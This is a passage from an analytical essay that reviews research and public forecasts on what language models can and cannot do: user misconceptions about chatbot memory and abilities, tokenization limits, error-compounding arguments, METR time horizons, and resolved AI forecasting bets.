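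A request that assumes an ability is only indirect evidence that the user believes the chatbot has it. Some users may have been testing the chatbot, and others had probably pasted in homework without considering which parts it could do. The researchers marked 79 of the 450 conversations as possible coursework. The evidence is stronger when a user persists. One person asked five times for graphs of stock prices and finally told the chatbot that it could take screenshots of Python's results.

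The 450 conversations are about 4% of those screened. O'Brien and colleagues treat their counts as lower bounds, not estimates of how common the beliefs are. The study also can't show whether overrating is more common than underrating, because the researchers searched only for abilities that the chatbot lacked. The logs also wouldn't show when a user never asked for something the chatbot could have done.

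### What people think a chatbot remembers

Interviews can examine beliefs more directly. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* reports interviews with 18 Chinese users, most of them students in their early twenties, mainly about ChatGPT's memory feature. The researchers found four mental models.

Some participants believed that the chatbot's memory ends with the conversation, and they opened a new chat when it got stuck on a bad instruction. This is the only one of the four mental models that the researchers tie directly to a habit. They also suspect that these users reveal more because they expect the chatbot to forget it.

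Others thought the chatbot remembered people by training on what they said. One participant asked whether it labelled old chats and fed them back into the model, and feared that this had been happening from the start. People who believe this have reason to fear that their private information will reach strangers.

A third group, often with some technical background, pictured memory as a process that selects or condenses information. One participant thought the system analysed the conversation, extracted the important points and put them in a separate "memory", but doubted that deleting a memory would remove it from the company's database. Another, who thought memory was the model's own summary of the input, removed identifying details before entering text and did not want the feature.

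The remaining mental model was uncertainty about how memory worked. One participant said, "I don't know how it works," and another was unsure whether a memory function existed. Even a participant who did AI research had never used it. The first participant kept political views out of the chats, but people with quite different ideas about memory also withheld information, so this caution did not necessarily come from any one belief.

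*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT had stored about 80 regular users. The users donated their ChatGPT histories, which European data protection law entitles them to obtain. In these logs, ChatGPT saved a memory by sending a short text to a separate tool called "bio". The researchers found 2,050 of these entries, from 65 of the users. Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed a message with a word such as "remember" or "save". The researchers detected no request for the other 96%, although a word search could miss an unusually phrased one.

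The conversations that produced these entries contained 22,971 exchanges, and the system saved a new memory in only about one of every eleven. About 52% of the entries recorded something about the user's state of mind, most often a wish or a goal. When the researchers had GPT-4o compare the entries with each user's history, it rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. After one user asked for bands like Nirvana, the system stored "User likes Nirvana."

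The interviewee who imagined extracted points in a separate store was therefore nearly right about saved memories. People underrate such a system if they think nothing survives a conversation, and overrate it if they think it retrains itself on every chat. Someone who assumes it has human memory may overrate or underrate it. They may expect it to recall a whole discussion when it kept only one sentence, or be surprised that it saved a passing request as a lasting fact about them. Dash and colleagues studied only saved entries, and products that also draw on old chats may recall more.

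### Whether a human-like picture leads to over-reliance

If people rely on models too much because they assume models have certain mental capacities, then changing that assumption should change how much they rely on them. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether the assumption can be changed and whether reliance changes with it in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*. The researchers randomly assigned 470 American adults in November 2024 to watch no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes. One presented language models as machines that calculate likely text, another as tools for particular tasks, and the third as potential companions. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much language models had each of 40 mental capacities.

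People who had watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The averages were 5.00 and 4.47 for cognitive capacities, such as remembering and reasoning, and 2.15 and 1.62 for emotional capacities. Every group rated bodily capacities, such as feeling tired, close to 1. The effect remained when the researchers left out the capacities the video had mentioned.

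Viewers of the tool video, however, trusted the models' outputs more than viewers of the companion video did, with average ratings of 4.77 and 4.31. Trusting a model's answers is therefore different from picturing it as a mind, and people can overtrust a system they regard as a mere instrument. The users in O'Brien's logs who treated the chatbot as a calculator may have overtrusted it.

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues showed the videos to a new sample and tested behaviour as well as belief. The 604 participants answered eight difficult two-choice factual questions. Before answering each one, they read a prepared response from a fictional system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half of its explanations contradicted themselves. The companion video again raised the ratings of mental capacities but had no clear effect on reliance. Participants gave the same answer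 as Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen.

The one exception was when Theta contradicted itself. Participants who had watched the machine video then agreed with it 57% of the time, compared with 62% for participants as a whole. Explaining the mechanism may therefore have made people more alert to visible faults, though it did not make them more sceptical in general.

These results are much better evidence that a story can shape beliefs about minds than that those beliefs lead to excessive reliance. A single short video followed by a low-stakes quiz might miss effects that build up over months of use. The researchers also excluded people with computing expertise from the first experiment and largely excluded them from the second, so neither shows how developers or AI researchers would respond.

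### Anthropocentric bias

Comparing models with people can also lead observers to underrate the models. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf use the term "anthropocentric bias" for judging a model by how a human would do the task, and they describe two forms of it.

In the first, an evaluator takes a failure as proof that the model lacks an ability, when an incidental feature of the test caused it. One WildChat user asked for 56⁷⁹ × 9,206, a number with 143 digits. The chatbot replied with a Python script but said it could not run it. An evaluator who marked only the final number would record a failure at multiplication. But few people could produce those digits unaided either, and nobody would conclude that they did not understand multiplication. A fairer test would let the model run the script or write out its working.

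In the second form, the model succeeds but the evaluator dismisses the success because the model did not use the method a human would. Some unfamiliar methods deserve suspicion. Mitchell describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions accurately, partly by checking whether the picture contained a ruler, because doctors had more often placed one beside malignant lesions. This method fails when someone photographs a malignant lesion without a ruler. A method that kept working on new cases would be a real ability, even if it looked strange.

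Anthropomorphic and anthropocentric errors can both come from assuming that a model works like a person. Someone who assumes this will expect too much of a model after a success that would be impressive in a human, and too little after a failure that would be embarrassing in one. Lin likewise treats the claims that models think like humans and that they understand nothing as mirror images. People who make the first claim take fluent, friendly text as evidence of a mind, and companies encourage this by training models to speak in the first person. The second claim rests on treating a model's lack of a body, or its prediction of tokens, as proof that it understands nothing.

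Mitchell recommends the methods of psychologists who study babies and animals, which work against both errors. These psychologists cannot assume that a correct response has the same cause as it would in an adult human, so they spend years learning to design controls that rule out other explanations. Mitchell thinks AI researchers have not generally adopted such methods. An evaluator who did would vary the wording of a problem after a success and remove incidental obstacles after a failure.

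### When a product change makes a belief true

An obvious objection to O'Brien's study is that many of its users assumed abilities that assistants gained later. Assistants now commonly search the web, run code, produce images and keep notes from earlier conversations. O'Brien and colleagues accept that several of the eight assumptions in the study would be correct for such an assistant.

Some of these assumptions were already correct for other systems at the time. In July 2023 OpenAI began to offer a Python interpreter with GPT-4 to paying ChatGPT users, first as an option and later by default. During the period of the logs, a request to run a program could therefore succeed in ChatGPT and fail in WildChat's chatbot, even if both used GPT-4. Users who made such requests had a reasonable idea of what a system built on GPT-4 could do, but were wrong about WildChat's chatbot.

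The objection weakens the study as evidence that people overrate today's assistants. The reasoning behind the requests is still faulty, because fluent text looks the same whether or not an interpreter is connected. A prediction can also be right even if the explanation behind it is wrong. Someone who believes that a model constantly learns about new software will expect it to know the latest version of a library. An assistant with web search can often supply that version, but it does so by reading a page, without any change to its weights. The difference matters when the search is switched off or returns an outdated page.

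Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, allows for this kind of change. He rejects some readers' interpretation of the earlier paper as saying that a chatbot is just a next-token predictor and can never have beliefs. He describes a series of systems for which the word "belief" becomes steadily more appropriate. A bare model only assigns probabilities to tokens. A simple chatbot can hold a conversation, but it cannot check whether a particular pot is full of water. The word fits better for systems that can see images, retrieve web pages or run code, and better still for a robot that can walk over to the pot.

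Assistants will still differ as products improve. O'Brien and colleagues expect people to move between, for example, a workplace assistant that can read internal documents but not the web and an agent on their own computer that can open their files. Because asking an assistant what it can do may produce an invented answer, they suggest that the interface should list the assistant's abilities and the common ones it lacks.

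## Whether to predict from mechanism at all

Some people blame bad judgments about AI on dismissive stories of how models work, and others blame human-like ones. Both groups think a more accurate account would lead to better judgments. Other observers doubt this, and would ignore the internals and measure what a model does. The case against them is strongest where someone has reasoned from a precise account of the mechanism and then tested the conclusion.

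### Predictions from the training objective

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, reasoned from what training rewards, without looking inside the network. They predicted that a language model, because it is trained on next-token prediction (autoregression), would be less accurate when the right answer is an improbable piece of text, even on tasks where probability should not matter. Biologists similarly predict an animal's abilities from what it must do to survive. Clark's nutcracker, which buries thousands of seeds a year and has to find them again, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, which relies much less on buried seeds.

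The derivation uses Bayes' rule. Finding the most probable output for a given input means maximising P(output | input), which is equivalent to maximising

P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor measures how well an output fits the input, and the second how common that output is as text. If the input is a message in a simple cipher, only one output fits, so the first factor should be zero for every other output and the second should make no difference. But a network only estimates the first factor, so near misses get a value above zero. Suppose the hidden message is "Well, if they don't code, so be it", and the network's estimate of fit is 0.9 for "code" and 0.01 for "come". If the sentence with "come" is 200 times as common, the product of the two factors is about twice as large for the wrong answer. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the problem models are trained on has this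 form, not that models carry out this calculation.

They tested the prediction with rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet. They took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones to make a second, less probable set, and shuffled the words in that second set to make a third. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the original sentences but only 13% of the shuffled ones. Its mistakes also went in the predicted direction. When the hidden message was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", it wrote "own" instead of "owl". With a rarer shift of ten places, it once produced the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

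McCoy and colleagues also expected models to do better on tasks that are common in their training text. GPT-4 put words into alphabetical order with 80% accuracy and into reverse alphabetical order with 32%, and web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as the reverse. For numbers, web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 scored 82% on one and 80% on the other. The number results are evidence against the explanation that sorting backwards is simply harder.

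McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, extended the tests to five models and found the same effects. They claim that some tasks are harder than others, never that models can't do them, so they avoid the redescription fallacy. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) illustrates the difference between a hard task and an impossible one. It cites work in which GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 did well on common cipher shifts and worse on rare ones, and its method of writing better instructions helped most with the rare ones.

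OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was a harder test for the theory because its developers had also trained it to reason through problems. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. The gap between common and rare tasks nearly disappeared. o1 formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for first letters. A gap reappeared when the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that began with "i". The model also tended to write more reasoning text when the answer was improbable.

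The prediction about direction therefore held, but no one could have used the theory to predict how much better o1 would be. McCoy and colleagues explain the improvement by treating reasoning training as a second pressure on the model. This is reasonable, but a theory with two opposing pressures fits a wider range of results, and so predicts less, unless it also specifies the strength of each.

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) is a more recent test of unfamiliar tasks. It sets 80 programming problems in Python and in five deliberately strange languages, including Brainfuck, which has eight commands, and Shakespeare, whose programs read like plays. The code-sharing site GitHub had about 685,000 projects labelled as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare. The best of the five models tested, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved every problem in Python. In the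 strange languages, the highest score was nine out of 80, all from the easiest quarter, although the models had the language's documentation and up to five attempts with error messages.

This gap is much larger than the ones in the cipher experiments, but its cause is less clear. These languages are rare, and their inventors made them hard to use on purpose, so the test can't separate the effects of rarity and difficulty the way the sorting experiment could. The test also required models to write code in these languages directly, whereas an agent with its own computer might write a program to translate Python into them.

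### Why models miscount letters

In 2024, internet users discovered that chatbots often could not count the r's in "strawberry". The Argument, an online magazine, recalled in 2026 that most models back then got letter counts wrong about half the time. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) gives the usual explanation that the model never received the word as a series of letters. The software had already split it into tokens, perhaps "straw" and "berry", and replaced each with a number.

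If this account is right, models should find it easier to count letters in random strings than in English words, because tokenizers split random strings into shorter tokens. That might surprise someone who thinks models simply do best on familiar text. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on random strings, which averaged 1.9 letters per token, and on English words of the same lengths, which averaged 3.2. Only 25 of the 197 comparisons, which covered several tasks, showed a clear difference, but the random strings were easier in 23 of them. When the models had to give the length of an English word without reasoning first, their accuracy fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. This second result is weaker evidence, because words with more tokens are usually longer as well.

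However, models can learn which letters a word contains from text that discusses spelling or spells words out. Many people wrongly took the explanation to mean that they can't. McCoy and colleagues had GPT-4 spell 1,000 words that were each a single token, and it spelled 99.9% of them correctly. *CharBench* (2025) also found that errors in counting a letter depended more on how often the letter occurred than on how the software had split the word.

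Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, looked for the missing information inside small open models that had to answer without writing out any steps. The models did little better than chance when the right count was one, two or three. Yet the researchers trained a simple classifier that could read the correct count from activity in the early and middle layers. Components near the end of the network then lowered the probability of the right answer. In these models, at least, the failure came from how the information was used.

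Leading models have since learned to answer the original question, though not always its variants. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that in November 2025 the leading models counted the r's in "strawberry" correctly, but that a misspelling with an extra r and a distracting parenthesis misled Gemini. It also presents evidence that developers had trained models on the question. When OpenAI announced in April 2026 that ChatGPT could pass the test, TechRadar (2026) reported that users got wrong answers when they asked about "cranberry" instead.

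Larger models do better on simple versions of the task. In the tests by Larni and colleagues, an open model with 27 billion parameters gave the right length for about 96% of strings after seeing four examples. But when the researchers asked for the text between two numbered character positions in a long document, the best model was right only 6.75% of the time. The tokenisation account correctly predicted that letters would cause unusual trouble, but not when the trouble would end. It is also little help in judging a product that can count letters by running a one-line program.

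### What a fixed number of layers cannot do

A model can also get around the problem by writing the word out one letter at a time and keeping a running count. Theorists have proved more generally that writing out intermediate steps changes what a model can compute.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer does many calculations at once, but the layers have to run in order. The longest chain of calculations in which each depends on the one before is therefore about as long for a short prompt as for a long one. *Let Me Think!* (2025) describes the resulting limit. A transformer that has limited numerical precision and must answer immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which contains the problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth whose size grows no faster than a polynomial in the length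 of the input.

Complexity theorists believe that many ordinary problems fall outside this class. One likely example is working out the final order of five numbered cups after a series of shuffles. If the theorists are right, no transformer can do this correctly in a single pass for series of every length. Another likely example is deciding whether a route connects two points on a map of any size.

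A model that writes down the order of the cups after each shuffle has a much easier task, because what it writes becomes part of its input and it only has to work out one shuffle at a time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer can solve the cup problem if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the number of shuffles. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer with no limit on the steps can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. But *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that the gain is small if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

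The dismissive stories lack proofs like these, which specify the mechanism exactly. But the proofs also show less than people may assume. The limit applies to inputs of unlimited length, so it does not imply that a large model will fail on a list of twenty shuffles. Similarly, a proof that some set of weights would solve a problem does not show that training will find those weights. The claim that transformers cannot reason through long chains of steps is probably true of a single pass and false of a model that writes a chain of thought. An evaluator who forbids written reasoning is testing a weaker system than the one people use.

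### The case for measuring behaviour

Forecasters who extrapolate measured trends can accept all these results and still think mechanism is a poor guide. "It predicts the next token" was true of GPT-2, which could not reliably add three and five, and is true of models that have since helped solve open problems in mathematics. A description that stays the same while abilities change this much cannot predict the change. More exact accounts have to leave out something that may turn out to matter. McCoy and colleagues set post-training aside in 2023 because it was a much shorter phase than pretraining. A year later, o1 did far better on rare tasks after a new kind of post-training.

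A forecaster can predict what AI systems will be able to do without a theory of how they work. The forecaster picks a quantity, such as the length of the tasks that models can complete, measures it in successive models, and extends the line. Each measurement captures the combined effect of the data, the training, the harness and anything else that matters, whether or not anyone understands it. The forecast is a number with a date, which anyone can later check. Two forecasters with opposite folk theories can make the same forecast this way.

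Extending the trend line still requires assuming that whatever drove past progress will continue and that the measured tasks represent the ones that matter. The measurements alone cannot justify either assumption.

### Block's machine

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) argues that intelligence is more than the capacity to give sensible replies to anything someone might type. Block imagined a machine, later called a "Blockhead", whose programmers list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's remarks are all sensible. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. It does the same after each new sentence. The machine would pass any one-hour conversation test, yet Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had done all the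 thinking.

One objection is that nobody could build Block's machine, because the list, like a table of all possible prompts, would be far too long. Block considered a rough estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe, but answered that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the argument was about what intelligence means. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, objects to a different step, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, and not the process behind it, shows that it lacks intelligence.

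The physical objection matters more for judging a real system than Block allowed, because it means behaviour can rule out at least a complete table. But Block suggested that a smaller store of conversations, with tricks such as picking out keywords, might do as well as most people in a conversation test.

The machine also doesn't count against measuring capability, because it can hold a conversation for an hour. But anyone who had read its design, unlike a judge who had only talked to it for an hour, would know that it had no replies stored for the sixty-first minute or for news that broke after the programmers finished.

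Another of Block's examples illustrates the same point. Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by playing each one's moves against the other. His results are real, but they would not continue if one grandmaster left.

### Which untested inputs are alike

Evaluators face a practical version of this problem whenever they generalise from a test. McCoy and colleagues point out that evaluators can run only a finite number of tests on a system that people can use for almost anything. They have to decide which untested inputs resemble the tested ones, and they can't work that out from the test results. A perfect score on 80 problems in Python did not carry over to Brainfuck. GPT-4's score for sorting numbers in ascending order was a good guide to its score for descending order, but its score for alphabetical order was a poor guide to its score for reverse alphabetical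 order. Someone who knew only the scores on the common versions could not have told these two cases apart, but McCoy and colleagues had a hypothesis that distinguished them.

Someone who trusts only measurement can reply that evaluators should draw their test questions at random from the work the system will actually do. The success rate on the sample then gives a fair estimate of the success rate on the rest, without any theory of the mechanism. The estimate holds as long as the work stays the same, but it doesn't cover new uses or deliberate attempts to find the system's weak points.

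Evaluators can also search for the point at which a system breaks down. Dai and Fan's *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* has models count repeated symbols until they fail, which is more informative than a pass or fail at one length. But such a search explores only the feature that someone thought to vary. Reasoning about mechanism has been most useful for choosing that feature, as when McCoy and colleagues varied the probability of the answer. It has been much less useful for predicting how well a model will do or when it will improve, so measurement is the better starting point for those questions.

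### Where the views part

The views described so far give different answers to five questions:

- Does the mechanism set a ceiling on what models can do? Dismissive stories set a low one, and people who extrapolate trends expect forecasts based on it to fail.
- Does a success or failure reveal a part inside the model, such as a hidden chess engine?
- Do a model's workings show in what it writes, or in how it behaves in everyday use?
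- Does expertise help? If precise reasoning about mechanism pays off, people with more technical knowledge should make better judgments. If only measurement matters, their knowledge may mostly make them more confident.
- Can interpretability settle these disputes? Datta and colleagues found correct counts inside models that gave wrong answers. Someone who trusts only behaviour would want to know whether a finding like this predicts anything that a test would not.

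## Does the mechanism set a ceiling? The record of forecasts

Some people who think the mechanism limits what models can do have made predictions, and enough time has passed to check a few of them. A forecaster whose prediction was too low may have misjudged how much companies would spend, misread the question, or guessed, so the error is not automatically evidence against a folk theory. It can be blamed on the theory only if the forecaster stated a mechanism and derived a limit from it, and the outcome is clear enough for both sides to accept. Few well-known forecasts meet this standard.

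### Errors that compound

The argument with the clearest mathematics comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then Meta's chief AI scientist. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes a slide from the seminar that gives this formula "assuming independence of errors". If e is 0.001, a 1,000-token answer is correct about 37% of the time, and a 5,000-token answer less than 1% of the time. Training can make e smaller but not zero, so LeCun concluded that language models would have to stop generating text one token at a time.

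The algebra is right, as Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, so the dispute is about the assumptions. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never repairs one. In March 2024, LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption" but still held that the chance of a nonsensical answer grows exponentially with its length (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

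If a model fixes nine errors in ten before they do lasting damage, the rate of lasting errors drops from 0.001 to 0.0001 per token, and the 1,000-token answer is correct about 90% of the time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or beyond saving. At each step, a contaminated run recovers with probability r or fails for good with probability b, so the model eventually repairs a share r/(r + b) of its errors, which is nine in ten when r is nine times b. The success rate still falls exponentially with length, however, and at 10,000 tokens it is back to about 37%.

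It disappears only if the number of tokens that can ruin an answer stops growing with the answer's length. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites measurements in which only 5% to 10% of tokens depended on distant context, and argues that errors elsewhere do little harm. If 100 of the 1,000 tokens are decisive, the success rate is again about 90%. But a fixed share of decisive tokens only slows the decline, because their number still grows with length. For some tasks the number may level off, and then extra length does not lower the success rate.

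When errors are not independent, agents can do worse on long tasks than LeCun's formula predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports 23,392 runs by agents built on ten models. One of them, Qwen3 30B, completed 75.8% of short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, independent errors would give 0.758⁴, or 33%, but it completed only 22.2%. According to the paper, this is because an agent that has made a wrong move tends to persist in it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) also found that models make more mistakes when their earlier mistakes are in the context. Yet the average success rate of the ten models was 50.5% on long tasks and 52.1% on very long ones, and the leading three still completed at least 79% of the longest. With a constant error rate per step, the average would have fallen, unless the longest tasks happened to have easier steps.

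*Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* blamed the training data rather than the generation of tokens in order. It argued that a model that had seen many examples of its own mistakes followed by corrections would learn to correct small deviations. Post-training that rewards correct answers now provides similar examples, since the rewarded attempts can include mistakes that the model went on to correct. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, thinks models can complete increasingly long tasks mainly because they have become more reliable and better at recovering from errors.

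### How long a task models can complete

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating each model's success rate to those times. The 50% time horizon is the human working time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put it at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

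In LeCun's formula, a horizon 27 times as long means that unrepaired errors per hour of human work have fallen to about 1/27 of their former rate. The formula can describe this or any other success rate if one picks the right e. LeCun's argument derives a limit from a mechanism, but he gave neither a value for e nor a date, so no horizon could have contradicted it. The practical conclusion, however, that long outputs would keep going wrong until developers abandoned this kind of model, has fared badly.

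METR's data also allow a more direct test of whether failures are accidents that strike at a constant rate. If they were, tasks of equal length would have about equal success rates. METR's GPT-5 agent had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so it would have about a 50% chance on each run of a task near that length. METR runs each task six times, and at those odds all six runs would have the same result on only about one task in 32. But on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so its success depended far more on the task than on luck during a run.

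The horizons are less exact than they look on the chart. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

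Long horizons on tidy tasks also do not fully carry over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

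These results give some support to the view that AI systems face limits, but not to the claim that compounding errors cause them. METR and Naam point instead to missing context, messier goals and success that no program can score. One could make the compounding-errors explanation fit by assigning messy work a higher error rate, e, but only after seeing the results.

Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, makes a newer argument for a ceiling that allows for correlation between tokens. The paper argues that each task has a maximum reliability, which depends on how far the available context determines the right output, and that generating token by token lowers this maximum further. Missing context would also limit a person with the same information. The limit from token-by-token generation is specific to the mechanism, but using it to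 make forecasts would require measured values for particular tasks.

LeCun came closer to a testable prediction elsewhere in the 2024 interview. He argued that reasoning in language models was "very, very primitive" because the network spends the same amount of computation on every token, however hard the question. He expected systems that could plan their answers within a few years, but with a blueprint "extremely different" from that of existing language models. Six months later, OpenAI released o1, which still generates one token at a time but can use its chain of thought to spend more computation on hard problems. LeCun had already said that computation grows with the number of tokens. A defender could reply that training by reward made o1 a different kind of system, and "extremely different" is too vague to settle whether it did.

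### An object on a table

In January 2022, on the same podcast, LeCun gave the example of an object on a table, which moves with the table when you push it. He said this is so obvious that no text explains it, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text.

This forecast predicts a limit based on a mechanism (training on text alone), and anyone can check it by asking a model. It failed quickly. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that a year later GPT-4 handled this sort of question with ease. The test is slightly impure because GPT-4 had also learned from images, and once LeCun's example was famous, plenty of text contained the answer.

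The weak step was a guess about the data. Even if nobody had written down that exact fact, people often write about trays, carts and spilled coffee, and a general rule that fits those sentences also covers the table. The host Lex Fridman made much the same objection in 2024, suggesting that one could infer gravity from enough jokes about dropped mugs. LeCun replied that most of what babies learn about the physical world is "just not present in text". That broader claim may still be true of skills such as climbing stairs, which he also mentioned. By then he accepted that a language model trained for it could plan a trip from New York to Paris, but only down to the level of detail that words can express.

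### A bet on image composition

In June 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw all the elements of a complicated scene but often combined them wrongly. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it put the lipstick on the astronaut. The blogger Scott Alexander expected slightly better language models to solve most such problems within months. A commenter called Vitor replied that DALL-E 2 failed because it lacked "an actual internal world model", and that truly solving these problems seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building a general intelligence.

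They bet $100, on terms that Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* sets out. On June 1, 2025, the best available image model would get five prompts, with ten images for each:

- a library scene in stained glass, in which a raven with a key in its mouth sits on a woman's shoulder
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- a digital picture of a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
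- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

Alexander would win if at least one image was right "in every particular" for three of the five. The writer Gwern would settle disagreements.

Three months later, Alexander claimed victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, using images from Google's Imagen. Imagen refused to draw people, so he had replaced them with robots. He counted the cat, the llama and the basketball as correct, though he conceded that the last robot was only "sort of" a farmer. Readers objected, and professional graders at the data company Surge accepted only the cat. Alexander withdrew the claim and agreed to wait.

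Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, repeated the test in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (2024), and the best model got two out of five right. Users of a prediction market had given Alexander a 62% chance of winning by the end of 2023. By the 2025 deadline, ChatGPT's image generator had gotten all five right on the first try, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

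Of all the cases here, Vitor's forecast best meets the standard. It had a stated reason, an agreed test and a judge, and it was wrong. The reasoning failed either because the newer system had acquired something like a world model or because the task never required one, and the bet does not show which. The result also does not show the effect of scale alone, because OpenAI had changed the method too. DALL-E 2 turned random noise into a picture step by step, whereas the newer generator was built into the language model and was itself autoregressive.

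The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, accepted the result but denied that it showed mastery of composition. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them or on similar examples. This is a good point, and it would apply equally to LeCun's table. Within minutes, Marcus found requests that the same generator failed, including a stage with a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear. Alexander had also reported that the picture for a harder prompt, about a newspaper-reading fox, was not quite right. Marcus blamed "limitations inherent in LLMs" and predicted that, when 2027 ended, such counterexamples would still be "easy to find". His prediction gives a date and a cause but doesn't define "easy".

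### What groups of forecasters expected

Groups of forecasts provide better data than single ones. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 people, including experts in the relevant fields and "superforecasters" with outstanding records. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had been resolved. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3%, and domain experts 8.6%. Across this question and three on AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%.

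Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, so general caution about new technology does not explain these errors. A dismissive story about language models is one possible explanation, but participants may instead not have known how fast scores were rising, or may have given too much weight to the usual pace of research. The institute published the forecasters' probabilities but not their reasons. It does report that, across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend.

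The AI Digest survey for 2025 is more helpful, because a few dozen of its 421 participants explained themselves. Epoch AI compared their forecasts with the results:

| Question | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
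| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

OpenAI's o3 had raised the level to about 72% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath while the survey was under way.

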